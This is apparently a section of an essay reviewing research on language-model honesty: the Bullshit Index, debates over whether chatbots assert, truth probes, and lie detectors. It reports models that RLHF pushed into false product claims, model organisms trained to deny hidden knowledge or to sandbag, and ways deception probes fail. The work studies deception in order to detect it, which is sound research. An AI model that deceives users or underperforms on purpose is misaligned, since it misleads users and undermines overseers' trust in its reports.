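Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measure how closely a model's claims follow its confidence. For each statement, they record the model's confidence *p* that it is true, and whether the model claims that it is true or false. They then calculate the correlation *r* between the two:

r = (average p when the model claims "true" − average p when it claims "false") / σ × √(q(1 − q))

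Here σ is the standard deviation of *p*, and *q* is the share of statements that the model claims are true. The Bullshit Index is 1 − |r|, where |r| is the absolute value of the correlation.

Suppose three speakers are each 90%, 70%, 30% and 10% confident in four statements, respectively, and each claims that two are true and two are false.

| Speaker | Confidence in the statements claimed as true | Correlation | Index |
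|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 90% and 70% | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Lying | 30% and 10% | −0.95 | 0.05 |
| Indifferent | 90% and 10% | 0 | 1 |

A liar scores as low on the index as a sincere speaker because what each says depends on what they believe. They differ only in the sign of the correlation between belief and statement. The index can also separate two kinds of hallucination, since a model that sincerely repeats a false belief scores low, while one that ignores its beliefs scores high.

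Liang and colleagues tested two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, as shopping assistants in 3,600 scenarios. A customer wanted a particular feature, and the assistant had private information about the products. This information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or was insufficient to tell. The team compared each model before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

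| Information about the feature | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the feature was absent, ignorance can't explain the false claims, because the model had the correct information in its prompt. The case where the feature was unknown is closer to an invented birthday. In one such scenario, a customer wanted a television with an OLED screen, and the prompt did not specify the panel type for two of the three televisions. Before RLHF, the assistant said that this information was missing. After RLHF, it said that these two televisions could offer "superior picture quality with deeper blacks".

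The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 after RLHF, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.216 to 0.355. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, but not much more confused about it. This supports DeVilling's suspicion of training for approval, at least when raters judge an answer before they learn how their purchase turned out. Liang and colleagues report that showing raters a simulated outcome first greatly reduces the problem.

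The same result counts against the broader claim that all language models are indifferent because they predict words. The models predicted words both before and after RLHF, but their claims followed their confidence more closely before it. Even afterwards, Llama-3-8b claimed the feature more often when it was present than when it was absent, so the truth still had some influence on its claims. How indifferent a model is seems to depend on its training.

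Liang and colleagues also report index values of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, which would mean almost complete indifference. These figures are less convincing because they come from scenarios in which the assistant mostly promotes or recommends something with a known drawback, and the team left out scenarios without one. If a model's confidence hardly varies between such similar cases, a correlation near zero may be weak evidence of its general regard for truth. The published correlations of −0.48 and −0.13 also don't match the index values, but correlations ten times smaller would.

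The index has other limits as a measure of honesty. It takes a model's confidence from the probability of the first token in its answer to a multiple-choice question, so it compares one kind of response with another and may not capture everything the model represents internally. It also fails to detect guesses stated as fact. A model that flatly asserts everything it considers more than 50% likely can score close to zero, because its claims follow its confidence even though its wording does not show its uncertainty.

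The index also cannot separate indifference from ignorance when a model has no information. If DeepSeek-V3 considered every birthday equally likely, it had no belief to follow or ignore when it answered. A model that cared about truth could not have chosen a date more accurately, and would differ only in whether it chose one at all.

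## The view that models make no assertions

Some philosophers think language models don't assert anything. The norms of honesty apply to what a speaker asserts, so if a model asserts nothing, it can be unreliable but neither honest nor dishonest. In the same way, a thermometer that shows 18°C in a room at 22°C is wrong but not dishonest. On this view, DeepSeek-V3 was not bluffing when it answered a question about a birthday.

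Producing a meaningful sentence is not enough for assertion. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) imagine ants whose trail in the sand happens to spell "N'djamena is the capital of Chad". The ants assert nothing, and neither does a person who says the same sentence to test a microphone. The dispute is about what else a speaker needs and whether a chatbot has it.

### Functions and sanctions

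Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that an asserter must meet two requirements. Its outputs must have a descriptive function, meaning roughly that they are supposed to be true or informative. The agents it deals with must also be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice governed by norms.

Butlin and Viebahn think base models lack the descriptive function, since pretraining only makes their outputs likely continuations of a text. Models fine-tuned for correctness, or for staying close to their sources, may have it. But they argue that people cannot sanction even these models.

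The sanction Butlin and Viebahn have in mind is a loss of credibility. It works only if people track a speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Users can track a chatbot's reliability, and training on human feedback makes a model sensitive to people's judgments. But they hold that a model has no interests, so nothing can be bad for it. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr quotes them drawing this conclusion about Google's LaMDA and DeepMind's Sparrow, two early conversational systems.

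To show why interests matter, Butlin and Viebahn describe a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People can track its credibility and it responds to their complaints, but it still doesn't seem to assert anything. Butlin and Viebahn conclude that correction is not a sanction unless the speaker has something to lose.

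### Respect between speakers

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, also argues that models cannot assert, but starts from what people in a conversation owe one another. A cooperative speaker has what Almotahari calls discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to the other person's goal in the conversation and to act accordingly. If the other person wants to know a birthday, a cooperative speaker tries to give them the right date.

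In a cooperative activity, someone who benefits from discursive respect ought to return it. A person who walks off while a friend is mid-sentence owes the friend an explanation or an apology, but a user who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is responding owes it nothing. Almotahari infers that chatbots do not have discursive respect for users, because users would otherwise have to return it.

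Almotahari argues that to assert something, a speaker must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that fully successful assertions do. This requires the ability to cooperate, and so requires discursive respect. Almotahari concludes that present-day models cannot assert. They may still pass on knowledge in another way, as a reliable clock does, and the argument allows that they may have beliefs.

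The inference from closing the tab is open to doubt. Users may owe a chatbot nothing because they cannot harm it, which is close to Almotahari's own explanation. The chatbot could still be disposed to give them accurate answers. Almotahari can reply that such a disposition counts as discursive respect only if it obliges users to return it. But then a model that avoids inventing dates and one that invents them freely both lack discursive respect, although they differ in just the way that matters to users.

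Almotahari also uses "assertion" in a technical sense that excludes the statements of very young children. Someone could accept the argument and still say that chatbots make claims in the everyday sense.

Other arguments concern a speaker's ability to reason about minds. On Paul Grice's account of meaning, a speaker intends to produce a belief in the hearer, partly by getting the hearer to recognize that intention. Tiehen argues in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* that models cannot understand causal relations, and therefore cannot understand other minds or perform speech acts. Williams and Bayne point out that Grice's conditions may be too demanding even for ordinary conversation between adults.

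### Why chatbots seem to assert

Williams and Bayne give three reasons to take assertion by chatbots seriously. One is that informing people is arguably part of a chatbot's function, since for many purposes people use chatbots only because their outputs are informative often enough.

Another objection to this view is that chatbots do different things with words. They ask questions, give warnings, quote other people and write stories. Researchers rely on these differences when they talk about hallucination. They don't count a false sentence in a short story as a hallucination, because the model has not presented it as fact.

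The third reason is how chatbots behave after making a claim. People expect someone who asserts something to defend it, give reasons for it, avoid contradicting it a moment later and withdraw it if it proves unsupported. Advanced chatbots do all of this fairly well, unlike clocks and recorded messages, which do none of it.

Anyone who holds that chatbots assert things must answer the objections about understanding, belief, other minds and norms, but anyone who denies it should explain why chatbots seem to. Mallory (2023) proposes that users are playing a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who asserts things, and that they can still learn from the game, much as they learn from a measuring device. Williams and Bayne object that on this view a chatbot differs from a calculator only in being a better prop.

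Williams and Bayne propose that chatbots make "proto-assertions". A toddler asked about her day might answer "zoo!" She may only partly understand the word, and she has little grasp of what her listener knows or of the rules for making claims. She is on the way to asserting, as a child taking a few unsteady steps is on the way to walking. Williams and Bayne think chatbots also have some of the abilities that assertion requires, or have them to a limited degree. The thermometer with the button has far fewer, since it cannot explain or defend a reading.

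Some philosophers reject this middle position because they think a speech act, such as a promise or a bet, cannot be partly performed. But the toddler's case is a good reason to doubt that assertion has a sharp boundary. When a child calls a rhinoceros a dinosaur, an adult corrects her without accusing her of lying. On the gradual view, people could likewise hold a chatbot to the rule against inventing dates, and correct it when it breaks the rule, without blaming it as they would an adult.

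### Whether the company is the speaker

Another proposal is that someone else asserts through the model. Williams and Bayne trace the idea to Philip Nickel, who describes a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The father is responsible for the request she makes. Similarly, a company might make assertions through its chatbot.

If so, the company asserts a false birthday when the chatbot hallucinates one. It has probably not lied, because nobody there has any view about the date. It is more like Carla, who made up a date, except that the company never chose this particular date. But it did choose to release a system that it knew would sometimes invent answers and state them as fact. Any dishonesty would therefore lie in that decision, as with the delivery company that rewarded its staff for naming dates.

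The company can reply that it warns its users. Google tried this defence in Germany after its AI search summaries falsely described two publishers' companies as scams with a history of fraud. Boyd (2026), in *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?*, reports that Google pointed to a notice that AI can make mistakes and users should double-check responses. According to Live Science's *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, a Munich court ruled on 9 June that Google can be liable, and distinguished ordinary search results from machine-generated assertions. The ruling can be appealed.

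A company can be liable for a statement it published in good faith, so legal liability doesn't establish dishonesty. But the notice is also a weak defence against a charge of dishonesty, because a blanket warning doesn't tell users which answers to doubt.

Löhr argues that the company behind a chatbot cannot be the speaker in most of its conversations. He imagines a future version of Amazon's assistant Alexa that keeps learning from its owner. If the owner orders chocolate and receives socks, Amazon owes an apology. But if Alexa wrongly says that the sun is shining, Löhr thinks it would be inappropriate to hold Amazon responsible, because its engineers could neither control nor predict that statement. He calls this a "speech act responsibility gap", since someone seems to owe the owner the truth but no one can answer for the statement. Löhr would rather extend responsibility to chatbots than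 conclude that they do not speak.

This argument works better for individual statements than for a general tendency to guess. OpenAI could not have predicted every answer from its two small models, but the newer one abstained far more often than the older one. Developers can evidently influence how often a model guesses, so they can be held responsible for it.

Williams and Bayne raise a more basic problem for the proxy view. A spokesperson who reads out a script only passes on someone else's assertion, but one who is free to choose the words makes their own assertions about what the company thinks. A chatbot composes its own answers, so it seems more like the second spokesperson, but then it needs the abilities that the proxy view was meant to do without.

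### Three tests for belief

Sincere speakers assert only what they believe, so accusing a model of insincerity requires some way of finding out what it believes. A model that gives a date without having any belief about it may still be asserting something, because people can assert things they don't believe. On a common view, a speaker must be capable of having beliefs in order to assert anything.

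A simple way to test what a model believes is to ask it under neutral conditions and see whether it answers consistently. The MASK benchmark does this. But if training has taught a model to give the same false answer everywhere, the test will count that answer as its belief. Neutral conditions can also be hard to find. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that models' beliefs depend on context far more than those of people or animals, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

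A second test looks for the belief in the model's activations. It suits philosophers who hold that having a belief requires some internal structure that reflects its content. But a probe may find information that the model does not use.

The remaining test is whether attributing a belief helps to predict behaviour. Interpretationist philosophers hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if it acts as a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would. Smolin and Wilder (2026) based an experiment on this idea in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, giving nine models 500 cases in each of three tasks: deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease, working out whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments.

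For each case, a model answered 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet. Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers with a single number *z*, the model's degree of belief. Their formula for a yes-or-no decision can be written with odds, where the odds of a probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*):

odds of "yes" = (odds of *z* / odds of *t*)^β

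Here *t* is the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to choose "yes" or "no", and β measures how sharply its choices change around that point. If *t* is one third and β is 3, a model that is 50% confident will choose "yes" about 89% of the time, and one that is 20% confident will choose it about 11% of the time.

To test the account, Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from the answers about likelihood and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of outcomes correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Weaker models were much less predictable and tended to change their decisions when the researchers described the same choice differently, for example as a bet instead of a rule about probabilities.

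This is good evidence that capable models behave as if they had degrees of belief, at least about questions with two possible answers. It doesn't show that those beliefs are accurate, and the experiment did not cover recall of obscure facts. But the method could help examine an invented birthday. If a model states "15 June" as fact and then accepts bets on that date only at very long odds, its behaviour fits a guess better than a belief.

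Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's degree of belief can change as it reasons. They had two models write several passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for several probability estimates after each passage. About half the variation in the estimates depended on which passage came before. A model may therefore hold different beliefs in two conversations, so contradictory answers do not by themselves prove that it believed neither. This explanation is less plausible for DeepSeek-V3's birthdays, because the model gave only dates, with no reasoning that could have led it to a different belief each time.

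### When the tests disagree

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to give models false beliefs and then tested how deep the beliefs went. They used Llama 3.3 70B in most of their experiments. One method was to train it on 40,000 artificial documents, such as textbooks and news articles, written as if a false claim were true.

The method often worked well for moderately plausible claims. A model trained to believe that cakes usually bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might use the higher temperature when writing software for an oven. Many implanted beliefs also persisted when the model was told to reason from first principles and when it debated another model.

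The three tests gave conflicting results for claims that contradict basic knowledge. One model learned from the documents that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when it actually weakens with the square. The table gives this model's results on the three tests, except that the result for activations covers implanted claims of this kind in general.

| Test | Result | Does the model believe the false law? |
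|---|---|---|
| Asking under neutral conditions | It uses the false law to solve physics problems | Yes |
| Examining activations | They differ from the activations for genuine knowledge | Probably not |
| Predicting behaviour | It applies the law in problems but identifies it as false when asked to criticise a text | It depends on the task |

If this model taught the false law to a student, it would count as sincere but mistaken under the first test, like Ben with his misprinted reference book, but its activations would suggest that it did not really believe what it was saying. It would also be hard to predict both its physics answers and its criticism of the text from a single degree of belief. In such a case, there may be no single answer to what the model believes, and if so, there is no single answer to whether it was sincere.

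Training a model to accept a blatant falsehood is unusual, so disagreements this sharp may be rare. Slocum and colleagues found much better agreement for plausible claims, and hallucinations are usually plausible.

### Moore's paradox as a test of assertion

If models make assertions, we might expect them to grasp what assertion requires of a speaker. Zheng and colleagues tested whether they do, using examples of Moore's paradox such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." They tested eleven open-weight models and Claude Haiku 5.5.

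The models judged whether such sentences made sense when a character called Robin said them sincerely. Overall, they accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones but more often than outright contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences made little difference in most cases. But when Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, the models' acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning on and 40 with it off, compared with 6 and 15 points for ordinary sentences. The models were evidently responding to whether Robin was asserting the words as well as to the words themselves.

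Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the models reached these judgments by reasoning about the speaker. They described 12 situations that differed in what was true, what evidence Robin had and what she believed. In the speaker task, each model rated how likely Robin was to say various things in each situation. In the listener task, it was given what Robin had said and rated how likely each situation was.

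As speakers, most models followed a belief norm. When Robin had good evidence that a glass skywalk was safe but believed it was not, they expected her to say it was unsafe. Most models also ruled out Robin saying "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is."

As listeners, however, the same models often treated that sentence as something a person in exactly Robin's position might say, although by their own ratings she never would. With reasoning on, model families accepted as listeners between 27% and 58% of the situations they had ruled out as speakers. With reasoning off, they accepted between 2% and 34%. Only 4 of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting were consistent across all 12 situations.

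The Qwen models and Claude Haiku named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models have learned Moore's paradox as a fact about sentences and apply a remembered rule without working out what the speaker must believe.

The experiment gives some support to proto-assertion, since the models can tell asserting from reading aloud and partly grasp what assertion requires. The mismatch between the two tasks suggests that they do not fully understand speakers. But neither result shows whether models themselves assert anything, because every task concerned Robin. Someone can know the rules of chess without playing, and people follow the norms of assertion without being able to state them. A model could judge all of Robin's sentences correctly and still invent a birthday when a user asks for one. A more direct test would compare a model's own flat statements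 with its confidence in them and check whether it hedges when that confidence is low.

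## Do models represent their false answers as false?

A liar believes that their statement is false. The views of hallucination therefore differ first on what happens inside a model when it answers wrongly. If DeepSeek-V3 represented 15 June as false while it wrote that date, its answer resembles a lie. If it represented the date as true, it made a sincere mistake, as the capability view holds. Or it may have represented the date as neither, like a person who makes up an answer and has no opinion on whether it is true.

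The date is the same in each case, so researchers have looked for the difference in activations.

### Truth probes and their critics

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) traces this work back to Azaria and Mitchell, who in 2023 trained classifiers that could predict from a model's activations whether a statement was true. In the same year, Marks and Tegmark found that a linear probe could separate true sentences from false ones when the sentences were simple, such as statements about where cities are. A linear probe is trained to find a single direction in the activations along which true statements score high and false ones low.

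Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested Azaria and Mitchell's method and another by Burns and colleagues. Both methods failed to generalise, even in very basic ways. The two authors identify the model they used as LLaMA 30B in a shorter article, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, cite an example from this work in which Azaria and Mitchell's probes misclassified negated versions of statements from their own training set. A probe that had learned to recognise truth would change its output when adding "not" made a true sentence false.

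Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that these methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons, even if models have beliefs. One general difficulty is that a probe can use any feature that separates its two sets of training sentences. If the true sentences are also more familiar, the probe can score well without responding to truth.

Later probes generalise better, though unevenly. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five types of statement, including definitions, facts about the world and facts about fictional worlds. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the others. But the same probes reached an AUROC of only about 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, when the model had changed its earlier answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all the data together did well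 on every kind of case, so the activations did contain information about truth when the model changed its answer, in a form that the narrower probes did not detect.

Most of these statements are about things the model very probably has information on. An invented birthday may be different, because the model may have no information that could distinguish a true date from a false one.

### Errors with and without information behind them

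*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides models' own errors by how they arise. Some come from associations the model has learned. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text, so a model may write that he was born there, when he was born in Honolulu. Other errors arise when the model has no information about the subject. For example, it may write that someone called Brenda Johnston was born in Portland without having learned anything about her.

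The team took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and turned each into an unfinished sentence, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". Two small open-weight models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, completed 12,293 of these sentences, using the most likely next token at each step.

To sort the wrong answers, the team ran each prompt again while blocking the model's attention to the subject's name. Attention is the mechanism through which the model uses earlier tokens when it processes later ones, so the model had to continue the sentence largely without the name. The team then measured how far the model's probabilities for the next token had moved. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and is larger the more they differ.

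If the probabilities moved further than they did for the average correct answer, the error depended heavily on the subject, and the team called it an associated hallucination. They called the other errors unassociated.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

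The dividing line is somewhat arbitrary. It is the average for correct answers, so some correct answers must fall below it, and an "unassociated" error just under the line may depend on the subject as much as those correct answers do.

Associated hallucinations looked much like correct recall inside the model. Corrupting the activations at the subject's name or at the last token of the prompt changed the output a lot for both, but much less for unassociated hallucinations. The team also compared last-token activations from different prompts using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. By layer 25 of LLaMA, similarity had fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated hallucinations, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated ones. When the model lacked information about the subject, its activations seem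 to have reflected mostly the wording that the prompts shared.

Part of this result follows from the sorting method, which selected associated hallucinations for their dependence on the subject's name. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for attention, but treat the tests on the name and the last token as independent support.

They then trained detectors to separate correct answers from each kind of error, using 1,000 examples of each for training and 200 of each for testing. The table shows the AUROC, averaged over five random splits.

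| Signal | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

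Detectors had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 on LLaMA's unassociated hallucinations, but only 0.48 to 0.69 on its associated ones. The probability of the answer did not help detect associated hallucinations, so the models were about as confident in these errors as in their correct answers. We would expect this of a sincere mistake, like the one Ben made after reading a misprint. A better probe might find something that these detectors missed, but these results do not suggest that the model took "Chicago" to be false.

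Associated hallucinations made up only 16% of LLaMA's errors. They were more common for well-known subjects. In the most popular group, 52% of answers were correct, 14% were associated hallucinations and 34% were unassociated hallucinations. Cheang and colleagues point out that if a large share of users' questions are about popular subjects, associated hallucinations may be a large share of the hallucinations users see. But even in the most popular group, unassociated hallucinations were more than twice as common.

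Training models to refuse gave similar results. The team trained one version of LLaMA to refuse 1,000 prompts that had led to unassociated hallucinations and to keep answering 1,000 it had got right. It then refused 82% of new prompts that had led to unassociated hallucinations, but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones, about the same as the 29.5% it refused among prompts it had answered correctly. When the team trained another version to refuse prompts that had led to associated hallucinations, it refused only 33% of new prompts of that kind.

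*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) suggests that errors can be hard to detect from a model's activations or uncertainty even when the model has the relevant facts. One test used questions about scientists that each depended on two facts, and included only those for which Llama 3.1 8B could supply both facts when asked separately. Six detectors based on activations or uncertainty had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.73 on the model's answers, and Azaria and Mitchell's method reached 0.67. A checker that compared the answers with full profiles of the scientists reached 0.93.

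### Why a detectable error is not a lie

Unassociated hallucinations differ from correct answers inside the model, which makes them seem better candidates for lies, but the difference may only reflect how obscure the subject is. Wikipedia page views detected these errors in LLaMA with an AUROC of 0.87, even though they contain no information about what a model believes. The best probe did only a little better, at 0.93. If the probe mostly detects unfamiliar subjects, it would also flag a correct guess about Brenda Johnston.

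*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a statement as true for a model if the model's knowledge gives it enough support, and as false if that knowledge gives enough support to its negation. If neither has enough support, the statement is neither true nor false for the model.

Suppose a model counts as representing a statement as false only if it gives the statement's negation at least 80% support. The model gives 95% support to the claim that one river is in Brazil, and 50% to the same claim about a river it has hardly any information on. A probe could separate many pairs like this perfectly without finding any statement that the model represents as false, because none of the negations has more than 50% support.

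Invented birthdays are harder to classify, for the same reason as Carla's case. If a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, 15 June is almost certainly wrong, so by these definitions it counts as false, but so does every other date, including the right one. Ada believed that 4 March in particular was wrong, whereas a model with no information about the date has no more reason to reject the one it gives than any other.

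So the errors that Cheang and colleagues could detect look more like Carla's or Dev's guesses than Ada's lie. A guess is not a lie just because the speaker's lack of information is detectable, but that lack still matters for honesty because the speaker could mention it.

### How lies differ

Lies are a useful comparison because researchers can choose questions that a model can answer correctly. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts such as "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" They defined the hallucination rate as the probability of a wrong answer to a plain question, and the lying rate as the probability of a wrong answer when the model has a reason to lie.

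The researchers used a method called the logit lens, which converts activations from the middle layers into words, to follow the lie as it formed. Chat models process a few fixed formatting tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. At these tokens, the middle layers already yielded candidate lies such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne". When the researchers switched off parts of the early and middle layers there, the model often told the truth instead. They did not find the same pattern when the model answered honestly.

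The team then looked for the attention heads, small components of the attention mechanism, that contributed most to lying. Switching off 12 of the model's 1,024 heads reduced its lying rate to its hallucination rate, so the model still made its ordinary mistakes when it could no longer lie on request.

This suggests that lying on request depends on processing that ordinary errors don't need, but the evidence about errors is thin. The team used questions the model answered wrongly less than 10% of the time when asked plainly, so they had few hallucinations to examine. They also chose the heads for their effect on lying. Some of those heads may only carry the instruction to lie and have nothing to do with whether the model represents "Sydney" as false.

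A chatbot that invents a birthday hasn't been told to, so lies told without instructions are a closer comparison than instructed lies. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama 3.1 70B a fact and a question about it. Some prompts told the model to deceive, while others only gave it an incentive to do so.

For each setting, Luikham calculated the direction in the activations that leads from honest to deceptive replies. For false statements, the two settings' directions had a cosine similarity of 0.52, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated directions. A probe trained on uninstructed deception had a balanced accuracy of 98% on instructed deception, and one trained on instructed deception had 89% on uninstructed deception. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so 50% is chance.) Steering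 with the direction from instructed deception raised the average score for false statements in the incentive setting from 6 to 85 out of 100.

Instructed and uninstructed lies therefore seem to have something in common in this model, but this finding doesn't extend to hallucinations. Luikham calls these false statements "fabrications", but each contradicts a fact in the prompt, whereas a model that invents a birthday may have no fact to contradict.

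### Lies that a model learns in training

Hallucination also comes from training, which can make a model say false things without lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. It might instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or it might produce the sentence as a conditioned reflex, without representing it as false. Cooney, Africa and Irving draw this distinction in *Did you lie?* (2026). They examined seven earlier families of "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to have some flaw, and found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

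Cooney and colleagues trained 13 new model organisms and checked for the hidden belief in each model's chain of thought. One type learned that its user was female and that it should deny knowing this. When asked to translate a sentence into French, it used the feminine form "allée", but when asked directly, it replied that it had no information about the user's gender. The translation makes the denial much better evidence of a lie, because the model used information it claimed not to have.

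The team tested four lie detectors, first on 31 open-weight models told to lie about trivia and then on the new model organisms. On the trivia, all four worked better with more capable models. Three of the detectors, two activation probes and a classifier based on answers to unrelated questions, had balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on the trivia but 0.50 to 0.65 on the model organisms. The fourth, a separate model that read the chain of thought, reached 0.82 on the model organisms, partly because the team had kept only lies that were visible there.

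Later probes were much better at detecting false denials. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 153,000 conversations, some of which combined information from several layers and many tokens. They tested the probes on eight model organisms that denied having a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. One of the larger probes had a median AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.62 to 0.75 for the earlier study's detectors, excluding its chain-of-thought reader. But asking the model whether it had answered truthfully, and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no", worked equally well.

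The weakest result, an AUROC of 0.63, came from a model trained to underperform at mathematics. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that without the example, the model may not have believed it had the goal of underperforming. If so, its denial was sincere, even though it had been trained to behave that way. Similarly, a model that has learned to answer every question about a birthday with a date could do this without representing any of the dates as false.

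### Do lie detectors respond to hallucinations?

No published study appears to have tested this well. An obvious experiment would run a good lie detector on a model's correct answers, associated hallucinations and unassociated hallucinations, and compare the scores with those for known lies.

Researchers usually exclude the honest errors that such a test would need. They keep only questions that the model can answer correctly, so that they can be sure a false answer is a lie. Cooney and colleagues do this in their trivia test, for example, so their detectors learn to separate lies from correct answers without any examples of honest errors.

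One of the model organisms invents academic references when it answers questions about AI safety. But the lie being tested is its denial when asked whether it deliberately fabricates references. A detector that catches this denial may not respond to the invented references at all.

The probes in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) detected a knowingly deceptive model in 96–100% of cases, but missed a model whose training had made it treat its harmful conduct as honest. If hallucinations are sincere, lie detectors should miss them too. But the second model was an artificial case about harmful conduct, so it is weak evidence about a model's state when it invents a date.

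### What a silent detector would prove

Even if someone ran the missing experiment and the lie detector did not flag hallucinations, that result alone would not establish that the model represented its false answers as true. A study of role-play shows why this inference could fail.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 responses from three models. Each model answered factual questions as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or an astronomer who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth. The team counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model said as an assistant, and tested eight earlier probes.

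On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes separated true from false answers with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. But the false answers always came after an instruction to play a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. When the true and false answers came after the same instruction, the AUROC of a probe from Cooney and colleagues, which uses the model's reply to "Did you lie?", fell from 0.90 to 0.33. Another probe's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.44, and those of two others hardly changed.

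Further tests showed that some of the probes were responding to whether an answer followed instructions. In one test, the model was told to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer appeared in round brackets, as "(13)", and the wrong one in square brackets, as "[11]". Almost every earlier probe scored below chance, and one had an AUROC of 0.03, meaning it nearly always rated the wrong answer as more truthful than the right one.

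This matters for hallucinations because a model that invents a birthday is usually doing what the user asked. A probe that responds to obedience would classify "15-06" as honest whether the model represented it as true, false or neither. Other probes in the study tracked how likely the response was. These would tend to classify associated hallucinations as honest, since the model gives them with high probability, and might flag unassociated ones only because the model spreads its probability over many answers.

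Natarajan and colleagues identify a related problem in a common way of training lie detectors. Researchers cut the last few tokens from a statement, then place it once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to deceive. The remaining text may be only "The blue whale is the…", which isn't yet true or false, so the probe has to learn the effect of the instruction. Among 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 71% of the variation in performance and the choice of facts only 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect an intent to deceive. Such probes could miss a hallucination even if the model represented it as false.

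Better training data can remove some of these faults. Von Klinski and colleagues added examples in which the model was told to answer wrongly, so that giving the true answer meant disobeying. Their new probe scored 0.98 in the shared-instruction test and 1.00 in the test with brackets. But they also left out every question that the model got wrong as an ordinary assistant, so even this probe has not been tested on honest errors.

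A lie detector that flags nothing also doesn't prove that a model is honest in general. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could reliably mislead people without saying anything false.

### What would show that a model takes its answer to be false?

A convincing probe would first have to distinguish falsity from unfamiliarity. This is easier with questions that have two possible answers, because a guess among many possible answers is probably false. Suppose a model with no information about a woman says she was born in the first half of the year. A probe that detects unfamiliarity will give much the same score to "She was born in the first half of the year" and "She was born in the second half", whereas one that detects falsity should score the model's answer as false and the alternative as true.

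If a probe passed this test, it would show that the model was insincere and, when there are only two options, that it also had the right answer, or at least a belief about it, and did not give it. A model that represents one of two options as false must represent the other as true.

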